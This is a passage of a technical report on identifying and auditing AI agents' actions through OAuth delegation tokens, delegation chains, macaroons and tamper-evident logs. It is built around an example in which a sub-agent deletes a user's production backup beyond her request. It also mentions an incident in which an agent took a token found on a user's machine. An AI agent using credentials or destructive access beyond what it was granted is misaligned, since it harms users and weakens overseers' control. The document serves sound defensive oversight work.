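`iss` identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service meant to accept it. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here about 15 minutes after the deletion. `jti` identifies the token. `sub` (subject) identifies Maria, and `act` identifies the actor to whom she has delegated some of her rights.

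For impersonation, the client sends only the subject token, and the result might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://backups.example.com",
  "exp": 1789352880,
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "scope": "backups:delete"
}
```

The backup service would treat a call with this token as a call from Maria. Jones and colleagues note that other parts of the identity system may have information about the impersonation but are not required to. The authorization server might have logged which client requested the token, and that log would be the only evidence that Maria did not make the call herself.

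A developer can use token exchange and still get impersonation. The actor token is optional, and without it delegation is impossible. Even when the client sends one, the authorization server decides whether to include the actor in the new token. It is safest to decode an issued token and look for the `act` claim. The server should also require the client to authenticate itself. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

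The old and new tokens have no lasting connection. If Maria's company revokes her original token after the sub-agent has obtained t-41, the new token may remain valid until it expires, unless the company's system has its own way of revoking it too. This is a good reason to issue tokens that last minutes instead of days.

The exchange also doesn't show whether Maria knew which agent would act for her, since the approval screen named only the platform. NHIMG's *OAuth on behalf of for AI agents clarifies delegated identity* describes a proposed extension to OAuth in which the platform would name the agent in its first request, so that the screen could show the name to Maria. When the agent later asked for a token, the server would check that it was the agent she had approved.

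### What a scope can express

The scope in t-41, "backups:delete", is broader than Maria's request to delete last year's test backups. The backup service could easily narrow it by defining "backups:delete-test", but specifying the year too would require a new label every January. MCP does not solve this. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the scopes that MCP and similar protocols standardize as coarse-grained.

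Scopes can also grant more than the client meant to ask for. Suppose the platform requests "backups:read" and "backups:delete" for two services, one storing test backups and the other production backups. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, this amounts to a request for every scope at every service:

$$\{\text{read}, \text{delete}\} \times \{\text{test}, \text{production}\}$$

That makes four combinations, including deletion of production backups, even if the platform only needed to read them. Separate tokens for the two services avoid the problem. The server may also grant less than the client requested, but it must then return the granted scope to the client. The record should contain the granted scope, since the requested scope may include permissions the client did not receive.

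A list of scopes also cannot forbid a combination of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send email. Each permission may be harmless alone, but the token cannot encode a rule against using them together to send confidential documents to an outsider.

An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replaces or supplements the labels with structured data. The client can ask for this:

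```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "backup_deletion",
  "locations": ["https://backups.example.com"],
  "actions": ["delete"],
  "environment": "test",
  "created_from": "2025-01-01",
  "created_to": "2025-12-31"
}]
```

The standard defines the first three fields and leaves the service to define others for each `type`. 

In this example, the service has defined fields for the environment and the two dates. If it enforces them, it will refuse to delete the production backup. Someone still has to turn Maria's sentence into these fields, and if the first agent does this and misreads her, the token will contain the mistake. The service also depends on correct labels, since a production backup marked "test" would pass the environment check. Even when the fields are accurate, the token records a permission but not Maria's own words.

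Structured details are also fixed when the server issues the token. *Bounded Agents* points out that neither structured details nor token exchange lets permission depend on what the agent has already done. A rule such as "stop after twelve deletions" needs a separate program to count the deletions.

An agent that needs more than its token allows can ask the user again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, recommends a protocol called CIBA for this. The authorization server sends a request to Maria's phone describing the proposed action, and the agent continues with other work while it waits. The server records her answer and the date. South also warns that users who face thousands of requests will start approving them by reflex, so a company should probably reserve them for actions as serious as deleting production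 data.

### Binding a token to a key

These limits don't help with attribution if somebody else can use the token. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares an ordinary *bearer token* to cash, because whoever holds it can use it. If a thief copied t-41, the backup service would log the thief's calls as those of run 7.

The remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key. Under DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449), the run creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one with its token request. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each call, the run sends a new statement, signed with the private key, that contains the type of request, the address, the time and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint, so a thief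 who has only the token cannot use it.

*Mutual TLS* achieves the same thing through the encrypted connection. The client presents a certificate when it connects and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service then compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the token.

Neither method helps if the thief, or a misbehaving agent, can also reach the private key. In the PocketOS incident, the agent found a token on the user's machine. Binding the token to a key would have stopped the agent only if the key had been stored somewhere else. A stricter arrangement, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* calls credential separation, keeps the credentials with an intermediary so the agent never holds them.

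Key binding can also improve the record. If every run has its own key, a valid signature shows which run made the call, but if the whole platform shares a key, it shows only which platform did. A DPoP statement covers the address of the request but not the body. If the backup's identifier is in the body, a saved statement proves that the key's holder called the deletion function but not which backup it chose. HTTP Message Signatures, a different standard, can cover the body too. The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) discussed using it for tokens in September 2026. Flanagan cautions that discussion by the group does not make a proposal a standard.

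### Role sessions in the cloud

Ordinary calls to AWS do not use OAuth tokens. The nearest equivalent is a *role session* under a role such as backup-cleaner. When the platform requests the session, it can include a session policy and session tags as well as the session name and source identity.

A *session policy* is a set of access rules for one session. AWS permits only what both the role and the session policy allow, so the policy can only narrow the role's permissions. For Maria's request, the platform could list only the identifiers of the test backups in the policy. The policy can hold at most 2,048 characters, enough for about thirty identifiers in the format of the deletion event above. *Session tags* are labels such as "request=4471", which access rules can refer to. AWS records them in the event for taking on the role but does not repeat them in an ordinary deletion event.

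| Part of the record | OAuth delegation token | AWS role session |
|---|---|---|
| User | `sub` | Source identity |
| Actor | `act` | Session name |
| Limits on use | `scope`, `authorization_details` | Role's policy and session policy |
| Expiry | `exp` | Session duration |

The user's name is weaker evidence in the right-hand column. An authorization server that follows the exchange standard checks Maria's token before it puts her name in the new one. AWS itself does not check the source identity in this way. The company can reduce this difference by having its own identity server sign a token that contains the source identity. The platform then presents that token to AWS in return for a role session.

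The caller signs each AWS request with a secret key, so a thief who intercepts one request cannot make others. But someone who copies the complete set of temporary credentials can use them elsewhere until they expire, unless the company's rules restrict where calls may come from.

### Which agent the name refers to

The `act` claim in t-41 identifies the agent as "cleanup-agent/run-7", but the exchange standard would also allow "cleanup-agent". If fifty runs of that agent were active on the same night, the investigator couldn't tell from the shorter name which one had acted, the same problem as with backup-cleaner. OAuth has never had a settled rule on whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it.

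The problem is older than AI agents. Richer (2010) proposed two extra parameters to distinguish copies of the same client, mainly to help users see which copy they were approving. In a later mailing-list dispute, *Client Instances of An Application*, Derek Atkins preferred giving each copy its own identifier and secret. *Dynamic client registration* does roughly this by letting a copy register itself with a server on the spot and receive a new `client_id`. Parecki (2026), in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD*, objects that anyone can register anything, so the server has no real link to the developer.

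His proposed replacement has the opposite weakness. In *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the `client_id` is a web address where the developer publishes a description of the software. This links the software to whoever controls that address, but all copies can share one identifier. *Frequently asked questions*, from the login software vendor Stytch, presents this as an advantage because a server should have one ChatGPT client instead of 100. Sharing an identifier makes clients easier to manage, but it also makes it harder to tell which copy took an action. Neither approach identifies a run, since one copy on Maria's laptop may carry out hundreds of them.

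In *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), the `client_id` identifies the software, and a separate signed statement from an issuer designated by the client identifies the running instance. The authorization server names the instance in `act` when the instance works for a user and in `sub` when it works for itself, and binds the token to a key the instance holds. A companion draft, *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), adds the agent's platform, model and runtime environment. Both drafts are one person's proposals, and a newer draft has already replaced the first.

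The standards groups have not chosen an answer. At an OAuth meeting in June, someone asked whether identities from WIMSE, the IETF's working group on the identity of running software, would be enough, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The two groups discussed the subject again in a joint session in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants questioned the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers. She asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent, and argues that the service can often establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

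That is a fair point about access decisions. The backup service may not need to distinguish run 7 from run 8, but its log can still keep the identifier for an investigator who later does. A company that operates its own authorization server can put run identifiers in `act` now. Other companies may not know how to read them, because existing standards lack a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, as McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*.

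### Whether the service logs the claims

South argues that delegation closes the "auditability gap". At present, logs often show an agent's call as if the user had made it. With delegation, the credential contains separate identifiers for the user and the agent, so the program that checks it can log who authorized an action and which agent instance performed it.

The argument depends on that program logging both. Suppose the sub-agent presents t-41 to a backup service written before agents were common. Software that follows the JWT standard ignores claims it does not understand, so the service would skip `act`, read `sub`, and log that Maria deleted the production backup. The company would get the same misleading log as with her password, even though it had set up delegation correctly.

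The claims can also be lost before a call reaches the final service. For older services, South suggests a *gateway*, a program that every call passes through, which can exchange the detailed token for a simple key that the service understands. This is practical, but the service then logs only the key, and only the gateway's log records the call with both names. The claims can be lost in MCP too, because its authorization rules cover the connection between the agent's software and the MCP server, while the server's own call to the final service often relies on a custom arrangement.

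Azure's activity log and Google's Firestore can preserve claims from a caller's token, but CloudTrail's standard event has no field for an `act` claim. A company on AWS therefore has to copy the user's and agent's names into the session name and source identity.

Some authorization servers issue tokens that are just random strings. A service that receives one asks the server what it means, and the reply can include `act`. The service has to save that reply with its record of the call, because the server may no longer have the details when an investigator asks months later.

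For each call, the service or gateway should log the `iss`, `sub`, `client_id` and `jti` claims, the entire `act` claim, and the granted scope or authorization details, along with the backup's identifier. It should not log the token itself, since anyone who can read the log could use a bearer token until it expires. The `jti` claim is optional in a JWT, but without it the investigator may be unable to match the deletion to the authorization server's record of issuing the token.

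## Passing authority from one agent to another

Token t-41 identifies Maria and run 7 of the sub-agent, but it leaves out the first agent, which read her request and started the sub-agent. If the first agent misread the request, an investigator who has only this token will blame the wrong run. The token lacks the *delegation chain*, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed from the user to the actor.

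### From Maria to the storage service

Suppose the first agent's run is run 3. Authority then passes three times before the backup disappears:

1. Maria gives run 3 her request. Run 3's credential should contain her identity and a number for the request, and should let it list backups and delete test ones.
2. Run 3 gives part of the job to run 7. The new credential should keep Maria's identity and the request number, and add run 7 to the chain. It should also permit less, for example only the deletion of twelve test backups that run 3 has found, within the next fifteen minutes.
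3. Run 7 calls the storage service. All the identities should reach the service, but the programs inside it need permission for only one deletion of one backup.

Each hop adds to the list of identities and narrows the permission. South calls this narrowing *scope attenuation* and argues that the service at the end must be able to verify the whole path back to the user, not just the last agent.

Narrowing also helps investigators assign blame. If run 7's credential listed twelve backups and one of them was the production backup, run 3 chose it. If all twelve were test backups, the service would have refused run 7's call to delete the production backup. If the credential permits "backups:delete" in general, the investigator cannot tell which run made the mistake.

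### Nested actor claims

Token exchange can record the chain by placing one `act` claim inside another. Suppose run 3 holds token t-40, in which Maria is the subject and run 3 the actor. Run 7 receives t-40 from run 3 and sends it to the authorization server as the subject token, with its own token as the actor token. The server then issues a fuller version of t-41 (shown here without the fields that stay the same):

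```
{
  "jti": "t-41",
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent/run-7",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant/run-3" }
  },
  "scope": "backups:delete"
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the innermost identifies the earliest. `sub` always identifies Maria, no matter how many agents are between her and the service.

Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors in this list as "informational only". If Maria's company stops trusting the first agent, the storage service may not refuse t-41 on the grounds that run 3 is in the chain. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange instead, which it can do because run 3 is still the current actor in t-40.

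The rule still allows people to log earlier actors and use them in an investigation, but it makes them weaker evidence than the rest of the token. A wrong scope or current actor will usually make some call fail, and somebody will look into it, whereas a wrong entry further down the chain causes no failure and can go unnoticed for months.

Nested claims also omit much of what happened at each hop. They contain only identities, because Jones and colleagues consider expiry times and intended services meaningless inside `act`. The token therefore shows that authority passed through run 3, but not when, or whether run 3 had broader permission than it passed on. The standard also doesn't specify what happens when the same run exchanges a token twice. Some servers may list that run twice in a row, and an auditor could mistake the two entries for two agents.

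### False histories

The authorization server signs t-41, so run 7 cannot replace "run-3" with another name without invalidating the signature. Run 7 also cannot easily invent an earlier actor, because the server takes the earlier part of the chain from the subject token and checks that token's signature too.

Leaving an actor out is easier. Suppose run 3 carelessly passes on Maria's original token as well as t-40. Run 7 could exchange the original for a valid token that lists run 7 as the only actor, as if Maria had started it herself. The `may_act` entry can prevent this. If Maria's original token lists only the first agent as allowed to act for her, the server has a reason to refuse run 7.

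None of this protects against an authorization server that asserts a false chain. The server's signature proves only that it asserted the chain, and the earlier actors sign nothing. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the exchange standard also has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. In June 2026 the proposal was an individual draft without a working group's backing.

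A company can already have its authorization server log the old token's identifier beside the new one's. An investigator can then trace t-41 back to t-40 and then to Maria's login, and compare that chain with the nested claims. But the same server produced both records, so the agent platform's own record of run 3 starting run 7 is a better check.

### Transaction tokens

A storage service usually consists of several programs. A front end might receive the call, a catalogue program might look up the backup, and a third program might erase it. If each program logs only its immediate caller, the third program's log will list the catalogue program as the source of the deletion request, without mentioning Maria or her agents.

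Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, address this within one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security controls. The front end sends t-41 to a special token service, which returns a signed token for this one transaction. Each program passes that token on unmodified to the next. For the deletion, its contents might be:

```
{
  "iat": 1789352004,
  "exp": 1789352064,
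  "aud": "storage.example",
  "txn": "tx-8812",
  "sub": "maria",
  "req_wl": "frontend.storage.example",
  "scope": "backup.delete",
  "tctx": {
    "action": "delete",
    "backup": "snap-05f4example"
  }
}
```

`txn` identifies the transaction, `req_wl` identifies the program that requested the token, and `tctx` holds details that must stay the same throughout. If an attacker took over the catalogue program and substituted another backup, the next program could detect the mismatch. The token service must also keep the scope no broader than t-41's and refuse the request if it cannot determine that scope.

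The `txn` value is the most useful part for an investigator, because every program can log it. The route is less clear, because the token lists only the program that requested it, not those that used it afterwards. The standard fields can't record run 7 either. IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), a separate draft, would add an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that set it to work.

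A token can have Maria's name in `sub` even if she had no part in the request. When a program inside the domain starts a transaction itself, say on a schedule, it may ask for a token on behalf of a particular user. As evidence, it can present a statement that it signed itself, or even an unsigned one. The token service has to authenticate the program and decide whether to allow the request. To judge whether Maria was involved, an auditor should check what the program presented to get the token.

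As with access tokens, programs must not log the complete token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow them to log either a hash of the token or its contents with the signature removed. The OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft by August 2026, but a write-up was still needed before the group could submit the draft to the IESG, the body that approves IETF standards.

### Crossing into another organisation

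Transaction tokens are valid only in the trust domain that issued them. If a separate company runs the storage service, that company has its own authorization server, which needs some reason to believe a claim about Maria. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine two existing OAuth methods to supply one:

1. Run 7 asks its own company's authorization server to exchange its token for a *JWT authorization grant*, a signed statement addressed to the storage company's authorization server.
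2. Run 7 presents the grant to that server, which checks the signature against a public key that it already trusts.
3. The storage company's server issues its own access token.
4. Run 7 uses the new token to call the storage service.

Both servers affect whether the chain survives. The first may add, remove or change claims when it writes the grant. It might sensibly replace Maria's email address with a pseudonym, but it could also leave out run 3. The storage company's server must refuse a grant if it cannot identify the subject, but Schwenkschuster and colleagues treat information about services called earlier as optional. By August 2026 their draft was in the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a proposed standard.

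*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) fills in the details for a common case, in which Maria signs in to both the agent platform and the storage company through her employer's login service. The storage company already trusts that service to identify her, so the platform can exchange the proof of her login for a grant called an ID-JAG and present it to the storage company's authorization server. That server still decides what to permit and issues the access token.

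Under ordinary OAuth, two applications connect directly and the employer's login service has no record of it. With ID-JAG, the login service issues the grant, so it can log which application requested access to which other one, and for whom. However, ID-JAG skips the screen where Maria would approve the connection. A valid grant shows that company policy allowed the platform to reach the backups, but it doesn't show that Maria agreed to this use.

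Identifiers can also change between services. The platform may have one `client_id` at the login service and another at the storage company, and Maria may have a different account identifier at each. The storage company may create an account for her during the transaction. Someone has to keep the mapping between these identifiers, or the investigator won't be able to connect the two logs, even if both are accurate.

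In May 2026, ID-JAG was a working-group draft in its fifth version, much earlier in the standards process than the general chaining method. Its treatment of agents has been changing. Aaron (2026) reports in *I-D Action* that the previous version removed wording that discouraged clients from sending an actor token.

One deletion could now involve an ID-JAG, an access token and a transaction token. McGuinness points out that servers have no standard way to indicate to each other whether they support actor claims, or to mark an actor as an agent, a person or an ordinary program. So the chain of actors can be lost when one kind of token replaces another, without any call failing.

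### Adding restrictions without asking the issuer

In all these methods, a server has to issue a new token before an agent can pass on narrower authority. This is slow if an agent starts hundreds of sub-agents, and impossible if the agent cannot reach the server. *Macaroons* and *Biscuits* are token formats that let the holder add a restriction without contacting the server.

A macaroon depends on a *keyed hash*, a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a secret key. The service that issues the macaroon chooses a secret root key $K$ and an identifier $n$, and computes the first signature:

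$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, n)$$

HMAC is a standard keyed hash, with the key written first. To add a restriction $c_i$, the holder uses the previous signature as the key:

$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The holder then passes on the identifier, all the restrictions and the newest signature, but keeps the previous signature to itself.

Suppose the storage service has issued run 3 a macaroon that permits any deletion, with the identifier m-17 and the signature $\sigma_0$. Before starting run 7, run 3 adds the restriction "environment = test" by computing

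$$\sigma_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_0, \text{"environment = test"}).$$

Run 7 receives m-17, the restriction and $\sigma_1$. When it tries to delete the production backup, the service looks up $K$, recomputes $\sigma_0$ and then $\sigma_1$, and confirms that the signature matches. The service then checks the backup against the restriction and refuses the deletion because the backup belongs to production.

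If run 7 deletes the restriction and sends only m-17 with $\sigma_1$, the service computes $\sigma_0$, which does not match $\sigma_1$. To succeed, run 7 would need $\sigma_0$, which it has no practical way to compute from $\sigma_1$. It can still add further restrictions, such as an expiry time.

The restriction would have saved Maria's backup if run 3 had understood her request and added it. As evidence, however, a macaroon has two weaknesses. It does not show who added a restriction, since anyone who holds it can add text, including "added by run 3". Checking it also requires $K$, the same key used to create new macaroons. An outside auditor must therefore either trust the service's own check or receive a key that would let the auditor forge the evidence.

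Biscuit removes the second weakness by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains a fresh public key. Whoever holds the token also holds the matching private key and uses it to sign the next block, which contains another fresh public key. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole series but cannot use that key to create a new token. However, the fresh keys are not normally tied to a particular agent, so a reader still cannot tell which agent added which block.

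Such tokens are harder to revoke than tokens from a central server. South describes the problem as largely unsolved, because when a user withdraws an agent's access, no clear mechanism extends that decision to the copies the agent has already passed on. This somewhat overstates the difficulty when only one service accepts the token, since that service can refuse m-17, which also blocks every macaroon derived from it. But doing so would stop run 3 along with run 7, and if several services accept the token, the decision must reach all of them.

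The Shared Signals Framework, from the OpenID Foundation, is a protocol for sending such news between services almost immediately. South also suggests limiting a credential to a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage if revocation comes late. A limit of twelve would suit Maria's request, although one of the twelve operations could still be used on the production backup.

### Choosing between the methods

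In the table, "offline" means that an agent can pass on narrower authority without contacting a server.

| Method | Who can verify the chain? | Offline? | What does it show? | How does revocation work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` claims | Anyone with the issuer's public key, who must trust the issuer about earlier actors | No | Each actor the server recorded, with only the latest scope | The server stops issuing tokens; existing ones may last until they expire |
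| Transaction token | Programs in the same trust domain | No | The user, the transaction and the program that requested the token | The token expires, normally within minutes |
| Identity chaining and ID-JAG | The receiving authorization server checks the grant; its services check a new token | No | Whatever both servers choose to keep | Each organisation stops issuing its own grants or tokens |
| Macaroon | Only someone with the root key | Yes | Each restriction, but not who added it | The service refuses the identifier, which stops all copies |
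| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Yes | Each restriction, but normally not who added it | Services refuse the token, or a block and everything derived from it |

None of these methods reliably shows both every actor and every restriction. For a company like Maria's, with one authorization server and a modest number of agents, token exchange is probably the better choice because the server logs each hand-over. Macaroons and Biscuits are better at limiting damage when agents start sub-agents very quickly. A company that uses them should have its agent platform log each hand-over, because no server records it.

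### Where chains break

Many services don't accept any of these tokens. An *API key* is a fixed secret that identifies an account or program, and a *cookie* is data that a website stores in the browser to recognise someone who has signed in. If run 7 uses the company's API key, the storage service logs the action as the company's. If run 7 uses the cookie from Maria's browser, the service logs the action as Maria's, which is impersonation again.

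Sweeney (2026), an engineer who is building a product for delegating credentials, raised this on an IETF mailing list in May. His example was a consumer whose agent shops at many retail sites, some of which only support sign-in by cookie. He asked a proposed group on auditing agents to cover chains in which some hops do not use OAuth, and to define evidence tied to the content of each action, whatever the site supports. Kuehlewind (2026), one of the group's proposers, answered that composing delegation chains was out of scope, although the auditing design should also work with other authorization methods. Sweeney has a commercial interest in the problem, but it is real, and the exchange did not settle who would work on it.

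As with other older services, a gateway can hold the API key and make the call, as long as it logs the whole chain and any request identifier the service returns. If an agent can get the key some other way, it can bypass the gateway, and the service's log will look the same whether or not the call went through the gateway.

Chains also break when an organisation reissues a token in its own name. Suppose the storage company keeps its customers' files with a larger cloud provider. The storage company accepts run 7's token but deletes the file using its own, so the cloud provider's log shows only that the storage company deleted something. The company may have good reason not to send the names of a customer's staff to a supplier. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little data as possible in a token, and mention pseudonyms as an option. An opaque reference that only the storage company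 can resolve would preserve the link without revealing Maria's name. If the storage company sends no reference, it has to log the incoming token's identifier beside the outgoing one's and be willing to show that log to Maria's employer.

The easiest break to create is inside the agent platform. Run 3 has to start run 7 with some credential, and the simplest option for a developer is to let run 7 use run 3's. The authorization server then receives no exchange request and issues no new token, so the storage service logs that run 3 deleted the backup. The record looks complete because it names Maria as the user and a specific run as the actor, but the actor should be run 7.

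A platform that uses token exchange can still have this problem. In the exchange described above, run 3 gives t-40 to run 7. If the storage service also accepts t-40, run 7 can skip the exchange and use t-40 directly. It is safer for run 3 to carry out the exchange and give run 7 only t-41. Binding t-40 to run 3's key also helps, unless both runs share one program and its memory. In that case, the platform needs to keep the keys outside that program and itself identify which run is making each call.

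## Making a log that cannot be silently rewritten

The evidence in Maria's case is spread across several logs, each of which its operator could edit. The developer of the agent platform has a motive to change the entry in which run 3 passed her request on badly, and a company that has lost its customers' data may want to delete entries from its own log. An append-only log would expose such changes, but only if somebody compares the log with something its operator does not control. The methods differ mainly in what the log is compared with and how much of that an outsider has to keep.

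### Write-once storage

The simplest protection is storage that prevents changes to saved files. Amazon S3's Object Lock feature lets a company make a stored version of a file undeletable until a chosen date. In the stricter of its two modes, not even the account's root user can lift the lock early. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for security weaknesses, suggests using Object Lock to protect CloudTrail's integrity files. It also suggests MFA Delete, which requires a second proof of identity to permanently delete a file.

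A lock would stop an engineer from removing the record of the deletion, which may be most of the practical risk for a small company. But it doesn't give anyone a way to detect tampering. An insurer who receives a copy of the log cannot tell from it whether the lock was on, or whether somebody edited the entries before storing them.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) wanted the operator of a log to have to prove correct behaviour to anyone who asked, instead of being trusted. Commercial products at the time were write-only hardware appliances, and Crosby and Wallach objected in their slides that the security of such appliances depends on correct operation.

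### Hash chains

Suppose Maria's company keeps its own log of agent activity, and the night of the deletion produced eight entries:

1. Maria's request reaches run 3.
2. Run 3 lists the backups.
3. Run 3 starts run 7.
4. The authorization server issues token t-41.
5. Run 7 deletes a test backup.
6. Run 7 deletes the production backup.
7. Run 7 reports that it has finished.
8. Run 3 reports to Maria.

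A *hash chain* gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $c_0$ is a fixed starting value. If somebody changes entry 6 to refer to a test backup, the entry no longer matches $c_6$. Removing entry 6 also breaks the chain, because $c_7$ depends on $c_6$. Swapping two entries breaks it too.

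A careful editor can avoid all of this, because computing a hash requires no secret. The editor can change entry 6 and then recompute $c_6$, $c_7$ and $c_8$. If the company signed every fingerprint, an intruder without the key could not do this, but the company still could.

Deleting the newest entries is easier still. If somebody removes entries 6, 7 and 8 together with their fingerprints, the log ends at $c_5$. The first five entries still match their fingerprints, and any signatures on them are genuine, so no calculation on those entries can show that three more once existed.

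The remedy in both cases is for someone else to hold the latest fingerprint. An auditor with a copy of $c_8$, which is 32 bytes with SHA-256, can recompute the chain from the entries and see that the result differs or that the log is too short to reach $c_8$. An auditor who has only $c_7$ would notice the loss of entry 6 but not the loss of entry 8. How often the company sends out fingerprints therefore limits how much recent history can disappear unnoticed. If it sends one every hour, that limit is an hour.

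How much this matters depends on whom you distrust. In the older research that Crosby and Wallach describe, the computer keeping the log can be trusted until somebody breaks into it, and the aim is to protect entries made before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start. Maria's case calls for their assumption, because whoever operates the log of an agent's actions may also be at fault.

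The chain's other weakness is the amount of data needed to check a single entry. To check entry 6 against $c_8$, an auditor needs everything that went into the chain after it. That is easy with eight entries, but in a log of a million, a randomly chosen entry has half a million entries after it on average. Even if the chain is built from 32-byte fingerprints of the entries instead of the entries themselves, the auditor needs 16 MB of them.

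### A tree of eight entries

A *Merkle tree* arranges the fingerprints in pairs, so that most of the log can be left out of a proof. The version here follows Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification of a log for website certificates. Every entry gets a fingerprint, every pair of fingerprints gets a joint fingerprint, and so on up to a single value, the *root*:

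```
                     r8
              /              \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
     h12       h34        h56       h78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The bottom row is $h_i = H(0 \,\|\, e_i)$ for each of the eight entries. The row above combines neighbours:

$$h_{12} = H(1 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(1 \,\|\, h_3 \,\|\, h_4),$$
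$$h_{56} = H(1 \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6), \quad h_{78} = H(1 \,\|\, h_7 \,\|\, h_8).$$

The same step twice more gives the root:

$$h_{1234} = H(1 \,\|\, h_{12} \,\|\, h_{34}), \quad h_{5678} = H(1 \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78}),$$
$$r_8 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678}).$$

The 0 and the 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from pairs. Without them, somebody could join $h_1$ and $h_2$ and pass the result off as a log entry, because its fingerprint would equal $h_{12}$.

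Now suppose an insurer has $r_8$ from a source it trusts, and the company hands over entry 6 and claims that it is in the log. The company also sends three hashes, $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$. The insurer computes:

1. $h_6 = H(0 \,\|\, e_6)$, from the entry itself
2. $h_{56} = H(1 \,\|\, h_5 \,\|\, h_6)$
3. $h_{5678} = H(1 \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78})$
4. $H(1 \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{5678})$, which must equal $r_8$

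This is an *inclusion proof*. If the company had changed the backup's identifier in entry 6, $h_6$ and every value computed from it would be different, and the company could not practically find other hashes that produce $r_8$. The insurer does not need to see the other seven entries, which may contain information the company wants to keep private.

A second kind of proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose an auditor saved the root just after the deletion, when the log had six entries:

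$$r_6 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, h_{56})$$

The log has since grown to eight entries, with root $r_8$. The company sends $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. From the first two, the auditor recomputes $r_6$ and compares it with the saved value. From all three, the auditor recomputes

$$r_8 = H(1 \,\|\, h_{1234} \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, h_{56} \,\|\, h_{78})).$$

If both results match, the same $h_{1234}$ and $h_{56}$ are in both trees, so the first six entries are the same and in the same order. This is a *consistency proof*. A company that had swapped entry 6 for a harmless one would need a value of $h_{56}$ that fits both the old root and the new one, and no such value exists unless the hash function is broken. If the company cuts the log back to five entries, the auditor sees that the log is shorter than before.

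The auditor must still have saved a root. If entries 7 and 8 are deleted before anyone outside has seen $r_7$ or $r_8$, the auditor cannot detect the deletion with either the tree or the chain.

The tree makes proofs smaller. Each doubling of the log adds one level and therefore one hash, so an inclusion proof for one entry in a million takes about 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a billion entries it takes about 30. A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than that. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison, which used a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while their prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine did the signing. Proof size matters because a log reveals tampering only if people check it, and they won't run checks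 that take too much time or bandwidth.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of such logs is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a *certificate*, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to the bank's domain. If an authority issues a certificate for that domain to a thief, by mistake or under pressure, the thief can impersonate the bank, and the bank may never find out.

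Certificate Transparency (CT) makes these certificates public. Engineers first specified it in RFC 6962, and version 2.0, RFC 9162, replaced that document in 2021. It works roughly like this:

1. The certificate authority sends a new certificate, or a preliminary version of it, to a log.
2. The log returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, which serves as a receipt.
3. The website presents the certificate and the receipt to the browser, which checks both.
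4. The log adds the certificate to its Merkle tree and publishes a *signed tree head*, a signed statement of the tree's current size and root.
5. *Monitors* download all new entries, and domain owners look through them for certificates that they never requested.

Nearly all public certificates get logged because of step 3. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a public certificate that comes without proof of logging, so if an authority skipped the logs, its certificates would not work in those browsers. Laurie and colleagues predicted that issuers would be strongly motivated to submit certificates once browsers refused unlogged ones.

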